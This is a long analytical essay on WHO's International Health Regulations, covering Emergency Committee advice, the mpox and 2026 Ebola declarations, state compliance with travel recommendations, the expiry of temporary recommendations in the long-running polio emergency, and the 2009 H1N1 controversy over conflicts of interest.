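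The Committee met again on 21 July for seven hours, with 15 of its 16 members present, and this time reached no consensus. By then, more than 14,500 cases had been reported in 72 countries, with five deaths. WHO still assessed the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe, as it had in June.

Two days later Tedros declared an emergency. Reuters' *WHO's Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation* (2022) reported that nine members had opposed the declaration and six had favored it. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022) gives the same figures and adds that Tedros called the split "very close" for a group that usually works by consensus. Because a majority had opposed the declaration, the term "tie-breaker" in the Reuters title is inaccurate.

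In the transcript of his press conference (WHO, 2022), Tedros goes through the five matters that Article 12(4) requires him to consider, with one substitution. In place of the decision instrument in Annex 2, he cites the three parts of the PHEIC definition and says that the outbreak had met them. He also gives as a reason for declaring that the scientific evidence was insufficient and left "many unknowns".

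Accounts differ on whether Tedros overruled the Committee when he declared monkeypox an international emergency. Hemmat and colleagues say he did, and that he was the first Director-General to do so. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies program, told reporters that Tedros was "not going against the committee", because it had not reached a consensus. The headline of Kupferschmidt's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* originally said that Tedros had "rejected" the Committee's advice. The published correction gives WHO's position that a committee without a consensus had provided no advice.

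WHO's position depends on a consensus rule that is not in the Regulations. Article 49 refers to the Committee's "views", and the members did hold views on 21 July. Tedros explained that they give their opinions in an informal round, or *tour de table*, because a vote would amount to a decision and the Committee does not make decisions. But the Review Committee votes, and its conclusions are also only advice. Under its rule, the mpox experts would have advised against an emergency by nine votes to six, and Tedros would have had to say openly that he disagreed with them. When a committee that works by consensus is divided, the Director-General can choose either way without contradicting its advice.

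He probably chose correctly. Reported cases had risen more than fivefold in a month, and the outbreak was still spreading to new countries. Clare Wenham, a global health scholar whom Kupferschmidt interviewed, thought the outbreak had clearly met the legal criteria, and that the Committee's failure to agree showed how inconsistently the process works. She said that for a declaration to carry weight, "governments need to trust that the process is the same each time".

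### A check, a shield or a brake

The Committee is a weak check on the Director-General, who chooses its members, decides when they meet and makes the final decision. Three times, Tedros followed its advice not to declare an emergency over Ebola, though he could lawfully have ignored it, and nobody outside WHO can tell whether he agreed with it. When he wanted to act over mpox and again in May 2026, the Committee could not stop him. It can embarrass a Director-General, who has to send every government the experts' views along with the decision, but only if those views are detailed enough to show a disagreement. The 217 words of 2009 could hardly have shown one.

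The Committee protects the Director-General better than it limits them. A Director-General under pressure from a powerful government to keep quiet can point to independent experts who recommended a declaration. This protection is useful, but a Director-General who wants to avoid offending anyone can also use it, by citing experts who advised against a declaration. During the Ebola dispute, critics had to argue with the Committee's reasoning, while its defenders replied that the decision was the Director-General's.

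Consulting the committee also delays declarations, mainly because of the advice it gives and the Director-General's willingness to follow it. Nine months passed between the first Ebola refusal and the declaration, and one month passed for mpox. When the COVID-19 committee split in January 2020, the wait was a week. Tedros could have ended any of these waits by disagreeing with the experts. Arranging meetings accounts for less of the delay. The experts met within 48 hours in 2009, and the mpox declaration came two days after the second meeting.

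WHO is at least more open than Africa CDC, its closest counterpart. *From PHEIC to PHECs* examines the expert group that advised Africa CDC on its 2024 continental emergency over mpox. Fifteen of the group's 20 members took part, and they reportedly considered political factors as well as medical ones. Africa CDC has not disclosed how they weighed these factors, or whether they decided by majority or by consensus.

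One improvement would be for the chair of an Emergency Committee to routinely ask one member to write the best case against whatever the majority prefers. This would take a few hours, and the result could go to governments with the decision. Signed dissents, like those the Review Committee allows, would be more persuasive, but they would expose members to pressure from their own governments, a real danger for an expert whom the affected state has nominated. An unsigned minority opinion with full reasons would keep most of the benefit.

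## What a declaration can make states do

A declaration imposes very few new legal duties on governments, even when the whole Emergency Committee supports it. Most of the duties fall on WHO, which issues temporary recommendations and, since the 2024 amendments, must also work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and other health products. States undertake to help when WHO or another state asks, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", so a reluctant government can easily decline. The declaration matters mainly because governments, judges, donors and companies react to it, often in ways that WHO has advised against.

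### What the Director-General can recommend

Under the text the World Health Assembly adopted in 2024, temporary recommendations are meant to limit the international spread of disease and avoid unnecessary interference with traffic. The Director-General can address them to the affected states, all other states, or both.

Article 18 of the International Health Regulations lists the advice that WHO's recommendations may contain. It gives thirteen options for travelers, up to refusal of entry, and its options for goods go as far as seizure and destruction. The Director-General could therefore lawfully advise governments to turn some travelers away, though WHO advised against general bans in 2014, 2020 and 2026.

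Article 17 sets out what the Director-General must consider when choosing from this list, including the views of the states directly concerned, the Emergency Committee's advice and the scientific evidence. The most demanding requirement is to consider measures that are no more restrictive of travel and trade, and no more intrusive to people, than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve "the appropriate level of health protection". If checking passengers at departure would protect other countries well enough, this requirement counts against recommending a flight ban. But no article defines "appropriate", and the Director-General need only consider such measures.

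Tedros's Ebola recommendations of May 2026 fit this test fairly well. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), he asked the DRC and Uganda to stop patients, suspected patients and their known contacts from traveling abroad, except for medical evacuation, and to question every departing traveler and take their temperature. These steps restrict far fewer people than an entry ban would. But Ebola can take up to 21 days to cause symptoms, so these checks will miss an infected traveler who feels well and does not know about the exposure.

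Tedros also asked the two governments to declare emergencies under their own laws, as appropriate, and advised their neighbors to treat even one suspected case as a health emergency. WHO's advice works only if governments use such powers, and ignoring a recommendation does not in itself break international law.

### Going further than WHO advises

Article 43 lets a state adopt stricter measures than WHO recommends, on conditions that do bind it:

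- The state must base the measure on scientific principles, on the available evidence of a risk to health and on any specific guidance from WHO. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information is available.
- The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of protection.
- If the measure turns away travelers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must tell WHO within 48 hours of starting it and explain the health reasons.
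- The state must review the measure within three months.

A government may therefore reject WHO's advice lawfully and still break the Regulations by imposing a needlessly harsh ban or failing to explain it. No one has to approve the measure beforehand, however, and afterward Article 43 gives WHO only the right to ask the state to reconsider, contrary to Khabook's claim in Völkerrechtsblog that states must revise or remove measures WHO finds unjustified. A country harmed by a ban can request consultations, which the Director-General may help to arrange. The two governments must keep the information they exchange confidential unless they agree otherwise, so the harmed country may find it hard to use it to embarrass the other.

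Lawyers disagree about how much these conditions rule out. Khabook argues that blanket bans fit poorly with Article 43, since studies of earlier outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of a disease without preventing it. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* is harsher, describing the COVID-19 bans as reflexive, often discriminatory and lacking public health justification. But *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* calls the criteria "somewhat malleable" in that pandemic, partly because the evidence was limited and changing quickly. The main difficulty seems to be that early in an outbreak, when governments most want to close their borders, there is usually too little evidence to prove them wrong. Delaying the spread can also be a legitimate aim for a country with few hospitals.

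### Laws, decrees and courts

In most countries a declaration does not automatically activate any emergency law. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, found that only 16% of them mentioned the PHEIC in their national legislation, while 37.5% mentioned a pandemic. Where a declaration has no automatic effect, a minister or parliament has to decide to act, using the powers national law already provides.

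Governments and judges nonetheless routinely relied on the declaration during COVID-19. Khabook describes this as "de facto authority", influence that does not depend on a legal power to command. A health minister can cite the PHEIC even if the law does not mention it, and when defending a quarantine order will naturally point out that an international agency has confirmed the danger.

A PHEIC declaration can lend misleading support to national measures. An outbreak can meet the definition of a PHEIC without justifying a particular curfew or school closure, and a government can cite the declaration in support of a travel ban that the Director-General who issued it has advised against. A judge who wants to know whether WHO supports a measure should read the recommendations.

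National responses also differ widely. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* points out that an outbreak can lead to simultaneous emergencies in many legal systems without producing uniform measures.

### Donors, airlines and insurers

A declaration can help raise money, though the Regulations do not set an amount donors must pay. After the Ebola declaration of 2026, according to Khabook, the European Union provided €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of emergency supplies. Germany pledged about €160 million to the DRC and Uganda for 2026 and 2027, but the pledge was for broader development aid, so it is hard to attribute to the declaration. Field coordinators still reported shortages.

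A declaration could not quickly repair the damage from earlier cuts. The United States had canceled about 80% of the global health awards made by USAID, its foreign aid agency, and thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks had lost their jobs. Khabook says these losses are why American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed a border.

Companies also respond to declarations, though WHO has no authority over them. Article 24 requires states to do what they practicably can to make airlines and shipping lines follow measures that WHO has recommended and the state has adopted. It does not oblige airlines to keep flying. During the West African Ebola epidemic, many airlines suspended flights although WHO discouraged it, and the medical article *Ebola* reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six. The restrictions also slowed deliveries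 of medical supplies and the arrival of experts. In *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, Thomas Bollyky, who directed its global health program, recalled that insurers had refused to pay for rescue services. WHO's pandemic phases, a scale separate from the PHEIC, have also had commercial effects, since some vaccine contracts depended on them in 2009.

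### How many governments follow the advice

*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) covers 187 of the 196 States Parties, based on government, travel and news websites searched in March and April 2015 and inquiries to embassies where the websites were unclear. WHO had advised against general travel bans, but 43 states (23%) refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, mostly quarantine or a medical certificate, for a total of 58 (31%).

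Some of these measures also gave poor protection. Afghanistan demanded a certificate that the traveler was free of Ebola, although a test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms. Australia stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries but said this was not a travel ban. Bans were most common in the Americas, where 15 of 35 states had one, and in Africa, where 18 of 44 did. Romania had the only one in Europe. The survey recorded rules in force about seven months after the declaration, so it would have missed any that governments had already lifted. The remaining 69% were not necessarily obeying WHO, since some may have had so few travelers from West Africa that a ban seemed pointless.

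Far more states went against the advice in 2020. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January and recommended against travel and trade restrictions. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, compiled 11,431 travel measures from that year, mostly from media reports. Over 60% of WHO's 194 members had adopted at least one before the declaration, and all had by 18 March. These figures overstate noncompliance because they include health screening and travel warnings, which WHO's advice did not rule out. Full border closures are better evidence. Only six members had closed their borders completely before WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, but about 56% had done so by the end of the year. Among low-income countries the share was almost 80%, perhaps because they lacked the tests and staff for more selective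 measures.

WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) of 28 February counted 41 states that had officially reported measures under Article 43. Roughly 80 members had gone beyond health screening a month earlier, according to Grépin and colleagues. Some of those measures were only warnings, which states did not have to report, but the gap suggests that many governments also ignored the duty to report within 48 hours. The states that did report mostly said that they could not diagnose or treat many cases, or that too little was known about the virus. Fourteen of the 41 were small island states, for which these were serious reasons.

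In 2026, governments began restricting travel before Tedros had issued any formal recommendations. In advice published with the declaration on 17 May, he warned that closing borders pushes people and goods toward unmonitored informal crossings. PAHO (2026) repeated this advice for the Americas. Anderson reported that within days Rwanda had closed its border with eastern Congo, and the United States had barred foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan. South Sudan had no detected cases when Tedros issued his formal recommendations on 22 May.

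Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked the decision to the FIFA World Cup. The United States also arranged to quarantine Americans at a facility on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenya's health authorities. A Kenyan court suspended the plan. Khabook assesses the American entry ban under Article 43, but the United States had left WHO four months earlier and had little reason to worry about its opinion.

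Other governments imposed restrictions too. Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026) listed countries' measures on 28 May, and the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) followed on 1 June. These are journalists' lists rather than systematic counts, so it is too early to say whether compliance was better or worse than in 2014.

### Why a stronger power might not be better

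At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting in July 2019, David Fidler, a lawyer who has advised WHO, called the power to declare an emergency "radical" because it let an official make a judgment that governments had previously kept for themselves. The description fits the Director-General's power to raise an alarm, which can make an outbreak the concern of every health ministry in the world within a day. However, the Director-General cannot force any of those ministries to keep a border open.

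Declarations are not binding, which limits the harm a bad Director-General could do. One who declared an emergency for political reasons could not close a port or confine anyone. Critics still have reason to worry, because a country could lose flights and visitors after an unjustified alarm, and the Director-General could not order the airlines back. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) calls the consequences of a declaration "far-reaching" and criticizes states for not including a proportionality test, citing the mpox declaration made after five deaths. But a higher threshold would delay justified alarms, and the harm comes largely from governments and companies that disregard WHO's advice.

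Binding recommendations would commit governments to WHO's mistakes as well as its good advice. In January 2020 WHO recommended against travel restrictions because it saw little evidence that they worked. Grépin and colleagues report that later research supports some measures, especially quarantine combined with testing, if governments apply them early and to nearly all travelers. If the January advice had been binding, it could have forbidden some of these measures when they would have helped most.

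However, a declaration's weak control over what states do makes it harder to use. Fidler argued that when WHO refused to declare an Ebola emergency, partly for fear of travel bans, it effectively admitted that the Regulations could not restrain governments. The same fear can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. Uganda had only two known Ebola cases, both imported, when the United States barred Uganda's residents from entering in May 2026. A health minister elsewhere who finds two cases of an unfamiliar disease might weigh that example before notifying WHO.

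## How a health emergency ends and who reviews it

The International Health Regulations limit how long the Director-General's advice stays in force, but they set no end date for the emergency itself. Most emergencies have ended within a few years. Polio has been one since May 2014, and WHO has repeatedly extended its advice on it, which makes the time limit look weak.

### Limits on the advice, none on the emergency

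Under Article 15(3), temporary recommendations expire three months after the Director-General issues them. After hearing the Emergency Committee, the Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, change them or end them early. They may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination of the emergency. The Assembly normally meets in May, so this limit allows almost two years if the determination comes in June, but little more than one if it comes in early May.

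An emergency ends only when the Director-General decides it is over. Under Article 12(5), the Director-General consults the affected states, considers the same factors as for a declaration except the Annex 2 questionnaire, and consults the Emergency Committee before deciding. In 2024, the World Health Assembly added the ground for ending an emergency, which is that the event no longer meets the PHEIC definition. Read strictly, this rules out prolonging an emergency to keep donors interested or ending one because the public is tired of it.

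Under Article 49(7), a state where the event has occurred may propose ending the emergency, the recommendations or both, and may present its case to the Committee. This right is limited because only the Director-General can convene the Committee. It does not extend to countries that have lost trade but had no cases.

An emergency and its recommendations end separately, so either can outlast the other. When Tedros ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May 2023, the recommendations on both diseases stayed in place for another three months (Nannini and Burci 2024, *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*). Article 15(1) allows this so that WHO can guard against a disease coming back.

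Article 15(1) requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations during an emergency, but Article 15(3) forbids them to continue past the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The two rules seem to conflict when an emergency lasts longer than that, which the drafters probably did not expect.

### Renewing the Ebola recommendations

The 2026 Ebola emergency shows how renewal is supposed to work. Tedros issued the first recommendations on 22 May, so they were due to lapse on 22 August. The Committee met for five hours on 18 August and advised that the emergency was continuing. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), Tedros agreed, again found that the event was not a pandemic emergency, and issued new recommendations on 24 August.

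The second set of recommendations came on a Monday, two days after the first had expired. It was due to lapse on 24 November, and the Committee met a week earlier. WHO (2026) announced the updated recommendations on 27 November, though Tedros may have issued them before that. A gap of two or three days in non-binding advice does no harm, but it suggests that nobody outside WHO watches the deadline very closely.

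The expiry clause was still useful because it gave Tedros a reason to bring the experts back twice in six months. Each time, he had to decide whether the event was still an emergency and what governments should do about it. Cases were still rising, so the first decision was easy. His advice did change, and in November he called for better security and faster research.

The Assembly was in session in the week after this outbreak was declared an emergency. If that session counts as the first one after the determination, the cap requires the recommendations to end with the May 2027 session, and a long epidemic could outlast them.

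### Polio, an emergency since 2014

Wild poliovirus made five long-distance jumps between countries in 2013 and 2014, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. One was from Pakistan to Syria, which was at war, and another was detected in a sewage sample in Brazil. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency on 5 May 2014. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that she asked the Committee to reassess the situation every three months. The Committee held its 45th meeting on 14 May 2026 and its 46th on 30 September, so it has averaged one meeting every 3.3 months for more than twelve years.

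In 2020, WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* acknowledged concerns about the emergency's "lengthy duration" but called the situation "extraordinary". Two years later the Committee repeated the concern and said that WHO should explore other measures in future. CGTN (2023) reported that in August 2023 the Committee raised the idea of replacing the temporary recommendations with longer-term ones but thought it was too early to end the emergency. At the May 2026 meeting, its members again agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

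There is a reasonable case that polio remains an international risk. The wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) counted 40 wild-virus cases reported for 2025 by mid-January, down from 99 in 2024, but a German environmental sample had also tested positive, and closed borders had left many samples untested. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also spread among under-vaccinated people and regain the ability to paralyze. In 2022, genetically linked strains of this kind were found in Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Polio clearly spreads between countries and needs a coordinated response, but after twelve years as a declared emergency it is much harder to call it extraordinary, unless the word means only that the consequences would be grave.

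The recommendations are demanding for some governments. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-third Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022) advised states with the wild virus to declare a national emergency at the level of head of state or government, vaccinate residents and long-term visitors before foreign travel, and stop any resident without proof of vaccination from leaving. Vaccination is a small burden for most people, but the restriction, though classed as temporary, has applied to travelers from Pakistan for over a decade.

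Individual countries can leave the list. A country with a polio case must normally go 12 months without another, plus one month for testing and reporting, before WHO stops treating it as infected. It then counts as vulnerable for a further 12 months, after which the recommendations usually stop applying. Countries where the virus has never stopped circulating can face stricter tests. This limit is better designed than a fixed date because it depends on whether the risk has gone. But it ends the recommendations for one country at a time, and the emergency continues as long as the situation in any country worries the Committee enough.

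### Has the cap already been broken?

The first Assembly after Chan's determination opened two weeks later, in May 2014, and the second met in May 2015. On the plain wording of Article 15(3), the polio recommendations should have ended with that second Assembly, but the polio initiative lists a version that took effect in May 2026.

According to WHO's 2022 statement, Tedros "determined that the poliovirus situation continues to constitute a PHEIC" on 21 October and extended the recommendations from that date. This wording offers a possible justification for the extension. If each such finding is a new determination, the two-Assembly limit restarts every few months. Article 15(3) ties the limit on recommendations to the determination "to which they relate", and a lawyer for WHO could argue that they relate to the latest one. The duty in Article 15(1) to issue recommendations during an emergency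 would support that argument.

If a quarterly review can restart the clock, no recommendation will ever reach the cap in Article 15(3), and the cap has no effect. Lawyers generally avoid interpreting a treaty in a way that makes one of its clauses pointless. The word "continues" also suggests that Tedros was finding the old emergency still in progress, not determining a new one. Governments have tolerated the polio emergency for years, and such practice can support an interpretation of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on it. But when governments amended the Regulations in 2024, they edited the sentence containing the cap to mention pandemic emergencies and kept the limit.

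WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. As with polio, the recommendations stayed in force past the second Assembly, which met in May 2021, and lasted until August 2023.

Nannini and Burci, a WHO legal officer writing in her own capacity and a professor of international law, do not discuss the cap. They mention only the three-month expiry when they compare how long each kind of advice lasts. They see a way out through standing recommendations, which are non-binding advice on lasting risks that WHO can give without a declared emergency. WHO first used these in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, and Nannini and Burci thought polio might soon follow.

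Standing recommendations can contain the same measures as temporary ones, since Article 18's list of permitted advice applies to both. But for standing recommendations, the Director-General must first consult the Review Committee, whose members vote and may publish dissents, and then submit the recommendations to the next Assembly "for its consideration". The Regulations set no time limit on standing recommendations, but Tedros gave both sets an end date. Nannini and Burci think the Assembly might simply note such recommendations, give guidance on their length or ask for a report on how states carry them out.

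WHO could therefore keep its advice on polio, comply with the cap and give member states more say, but it would lose the emergency label, which seems to matter a good deal. *Achieving the end game*, an article about vaccination in Pakistan, says that WHO declared the emergency primarily to spur political advocacy and to use its temporary recommendations. The word "emergency" may well help a health minister who has to find money for another vaccination campaign. Political advocacy is an understandable motive for declaring an emergency, but the 2024 definition test does not allow for it.

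A smaller problem is that governments may have received the full statement of the May 2026 meeting at about the time its advice ran out. WHO published the statement on 25 August, according to *Polio* (2026), a page on the British travel health site TravelHealthPro. Recommendations that took effect in May would have lapsed by the end of August, a month before the Committee met again, unless Tedros renewed them in between without announcing it.

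A modest reform would let recommendations continue past the second Assembly only if the Assembly votes to extend them. States would then be confirming the measure after it was taken, when the decision is no longer urgent. A majority might use the vote to end an inconvenient emergency, but the Director-General could still warn about the disease and propose standing recommendations.

### Who looks back

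Article 54 makes the Assembly the main reviewer. States Parties and the Director-General report to it on how they carry out the Regulations. The Assembly must periodically review how the Regulations work and may ask the Review Committee for advice. That committee examined the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, and a separate Independent Panel reported on COVID-19 in 2021.

The Assembly works with limited information. The Regulations provide no way to monitor whether governments follow recommendations, and Nannini and Burci point out that WHO's annual report gives only totals or regional figures, so a delegate cannot learn from it which countries ignored the advice on Ebola. Reports on continuing emergencies can also lack detail. WHO's *Update on the ongoing public health emergencies of international concern* (2024), which the Director-General sent to a committee on health emergencies,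 has seven paragraphs on polio. Six describe the virus and the vaccination campaigns, and the last states that the emergency continues on the Emergency Committee's advice. It does not mention that the emergency was almost ten years old or that the Regulations limit how long the advice can last.

WHO also has an Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, which, according to WHO, oversees and guides its emergencies program, advises the Director-General and reports to the Assembly. The committee reviews how well WHO runs its emergency work. It could criticize a slow deployment of staff, but that mandate does not empower it to overturn a decision on whether an outbreak met the legal definition of an emergency.

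A government that wants to contest a declaration can use Article 56(5), which sends any dispute between WHO and a state to the Assembly. The article's other procedures (negotiation, help from the Director-General, and arbitration if both sides have accepted it) apply only to disputes between states. The Assembly can judge its own Director-General and hear a small country that would have little influence elsewhere, but it has no deadline, and Article 56 does not specify what it may order. A state that objected in June to a new recommendation would normally wait until the Assembly met the following May, and the recommendation would have come up for renewal three times by then. The delegates would also include those of countries that had closed their borders to the complainant.

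### Do emergency powers grow?

If the limits are this loose, a power that an agency takes in one crisis might become a permanent part of its authority, and WHO's history offers some evidence for this. When SARS spread in 2003, the old Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and depended on governments to report their own cases. No rule clearly authorized the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, to warn travelers away from a member state against its wishes. Under her leadership, WHO issued an emergency travel advisory in March, and in April it advised people to postpone nonessential trips to Hong Kong and neighboring Guangdong province, then to Beijing and Toronto. Canadian officials protested, and WHO lifted the advice on Toronto within about a week.

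Member states did not punish Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland for her actions during the 2003 SARS outbreak. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports of outbreaks and to alert other countries when necessary, after informing the government concerned. The International Health Regulations of 2005 then gave the Director-General the power to declare an emergency over a state's objection and to recommend travel measures.

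In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen develops a general theory from six episodes in which the UN Security Council, the European Union or WHO claimed exceptional authority in a crisis. In some, the new powers became normal, which he calls a ratchet. In others, a backlash led to a rollback, which reversed or contained them. He argues that the outcome depends on which side makes the more convincing case about whether the measures were proportionate to the threat. He finds that this explains the outcomes better than the design of the institution or the balance of power among its members. He classifies SARS as a ratchet and the 2009 influenza response as a case of rollback.

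The theory explains why Brundtland's critics failed. The epidemic was over by July, and few people wanted to argue that WHO had overreacted. But the theory is hard to test, because measures that seem to have worked are easy to describe as proportionate, and people may have accepted her actions mainly because the epidemic ended. The changes had also begun before SARS. The Assembly had called for a revision of the Regulations in 1995, and WHO staff had been using unofficial outbreak reports since the late 1990s, so Brundtland may have sped up a reform that would have come anyway.

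The 2005 Regulations approved what Gro Harlem Brundtland had done as WHO Director-General during the 2003 SARS outbreak, but they also limited her successors. Unlike her, they must apply a legal definition of an emergency, follow a 48-hour consultation procedure, hear the views of a committee and issue advice that expires. A power is easier to control when governments write it into law with conditions than when an official improvises it, even if the written power looks larger.

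J. Benton Heath's article *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016) extends the legal debate about emergency power, which had mostly concerned national governments, to WHO's declarations. The comparison with governments is useful but limited, since the Director-General has no police to command. The main complaint after the West African epidemic was that WHO had waited too long to declare an emergency, whereas the usual fear is that officials will be too eager to use such powers. Laboratories confirmed the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and WHO did not declare an emergency until August.

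Polio is the better example for those who worry about emergencies becoming permanent, though it does not quite fit either of Kreuder-Sonnen's outcomes. Twelve years of renewals have given the Director-General no new authority over governments, which can ignore the advice as easily as they could in 2014. But a limit that member states wrote into the Regulations, and kept when they amended them, has stopped working even though they never voted to remove it.

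## The 2009 H1N1 declaration and the charge of a false alarm

Critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm in 2009, five years before others faulted it for raising the alarm over Ebola too late. In April 2009 Margaret Chan declared the first emergency under the Regulations, over a new H1N1 influenza virus that the press called swine flu. The disease turned out milder than many experts had feared, and governments had bought far more vaccine than they used. By June 2010 a medical journal and a European parliamentary assembly were asking whether drug companies had influenced WHO. The critics had a good case against WHO's procedures but a much weaker one about its motives.

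### An emergency and a pandemic

Chan convened the first Emergency Committee by teleconference on 25 April 2009, after Mexico and the United States reported that the virus was spreading between people easily enough to cause outbreaks. The members agreed that this was a PHEIC, and she declared it the same day. The emergency lasted until 10 August 2010, and the Committee met nine times, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

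Chan also had to set the pandemic phase, on a separate scale from one to six. The phases described how far a new virus had spread. They came from WHO's guidance to governments on planning for influenza, and the Regulations do not mention them. Phase 5 meant the virus was spreading between people in two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant sustained community outbreaks in a second region as well.

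The Committee advised on both questions. On 25 April it left the phase at 3. Chan moved it to 4 on 27 April and to 5 on 29 April, when nine countries had confirmed 148 cases. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 cases, and on 11 June she announced phase 6 on the Committee's unanimous advice. This chronology comes from WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of a Review Committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine.

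The June announcement mattered more to vaccine makers than the April one because some governments had signed advance-purchase contracts that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The announcement could therefore commit governments to large purchases, but it was based on a planning document, and none of the safeguards in Article 12 applied to it.

### What the critics alleged

Complaints appeared in the press from July 2009, but the most damaging came the following June. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint inquiry by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance the scientists wrote. WHO had never publicly disclosed these conflicts and was still withholding the names of the Emergency Committee's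 members.

The same week, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) approved a report by British member of parliament Paul Flynn. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and national legislators sit in its Assembly. Flynn's report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), criticized national governments and EU health agencies as well as WHO. The full Assembly endorsed his conclusions on 24 June. PACE (2010) found "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic, and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fears.

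Some critics went further and said that WHO had rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. The conflicts of interest alone are not enough evidence for this. Paid work gives an adviser a reason to favor a company's product, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong or that it affected Chan's decision in June 2009.

WHO first replied to the charge about industry ties in a briefing note dated 3 December 2009, almost five months after the issue arose. WHO (2009) argued that it had legitimate reasons to work with drug companies, since better health depends on access to medicines and vaccines. Chan answered the BMJ in a letter on 8 June 2010, writing, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). WHO also pointed out that the separate group advising it on vaccines published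 its members' names and interests. This was a fair correction, but it made the secrecy about the Emergency Committee harder to explain.

The timing of the vaccine orders also weakens the charge. PharmiWeb, a drug-industry news site with an obvious interest in the matter, reports that journalists for *Nature* found that several countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Canada, had placed large orders well before the phase 6 declaration on 11 June. It adds that the BMJ inquiry conceded the point. The declaration could still have activated other contracts.

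### Did WHO change the definition?

Critics also said WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic so that a mild virus would qualify. The wording did change across WHO's three preparedness plans. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had spread between countries with disease patterns indicating that "serious morbidity and mortality" was likely in at least one segment of the population. The 2005 plan based phase 6 on increased and sustained transmission, and listed severity only among the factors that might help distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. The 2009 plan, which WHO put online the day Chan declared the emergency, treated severity as a separate assessment.

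Fineberg's committee concluded that WHO "could reasonably assert" that it had not changed the definition, because none of the plans explicitly required severity. That seems generous to WHO, since the wording of the 1999 plan reads like a condition. But that wording was gone by 2005, so WHO can't have removed it to suit this virus. H1N1 would probably have met the 1999 test anyway, since serious illness in one segment of the population was enough and the virus was unusually dangerous to younger people.

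WHO's changes to its website are harder to excuse. On 4 May 2009 one of its pages still described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Later that day WHO staff removed the phrase, and on 5 May they added that pandemics could be mild or severe, without noting on the page that the text had changed. WHO said the old text described a pandemic of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. Fineberg's committee accepted that the staff were trying to make the page more accurate, but said that the unannounced edit "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition". WHO has dated its page changes since that month.

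### The question of motive

Chan proposed the outside review, and WHO's Executive Board approved it in January 2010. She also chose its members, so the review was not fully independent. Still, the members took testimony in sessions open to the press, had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents, and interviewed critics as well as vaccine companies. Flynn and the BMJ's editor-in-chief, Fiona Godlee, appeared before them.

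The committee found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The outside pressure on record came from governments that wanted WHO to wait. John Mackenzie, the Australian professor who chaired the Emergency Committee, testified that several countries at the May 2009 World Health Assembly had made "quite an impassioned plea" against moving to phase 6 without good evidence of such spread.

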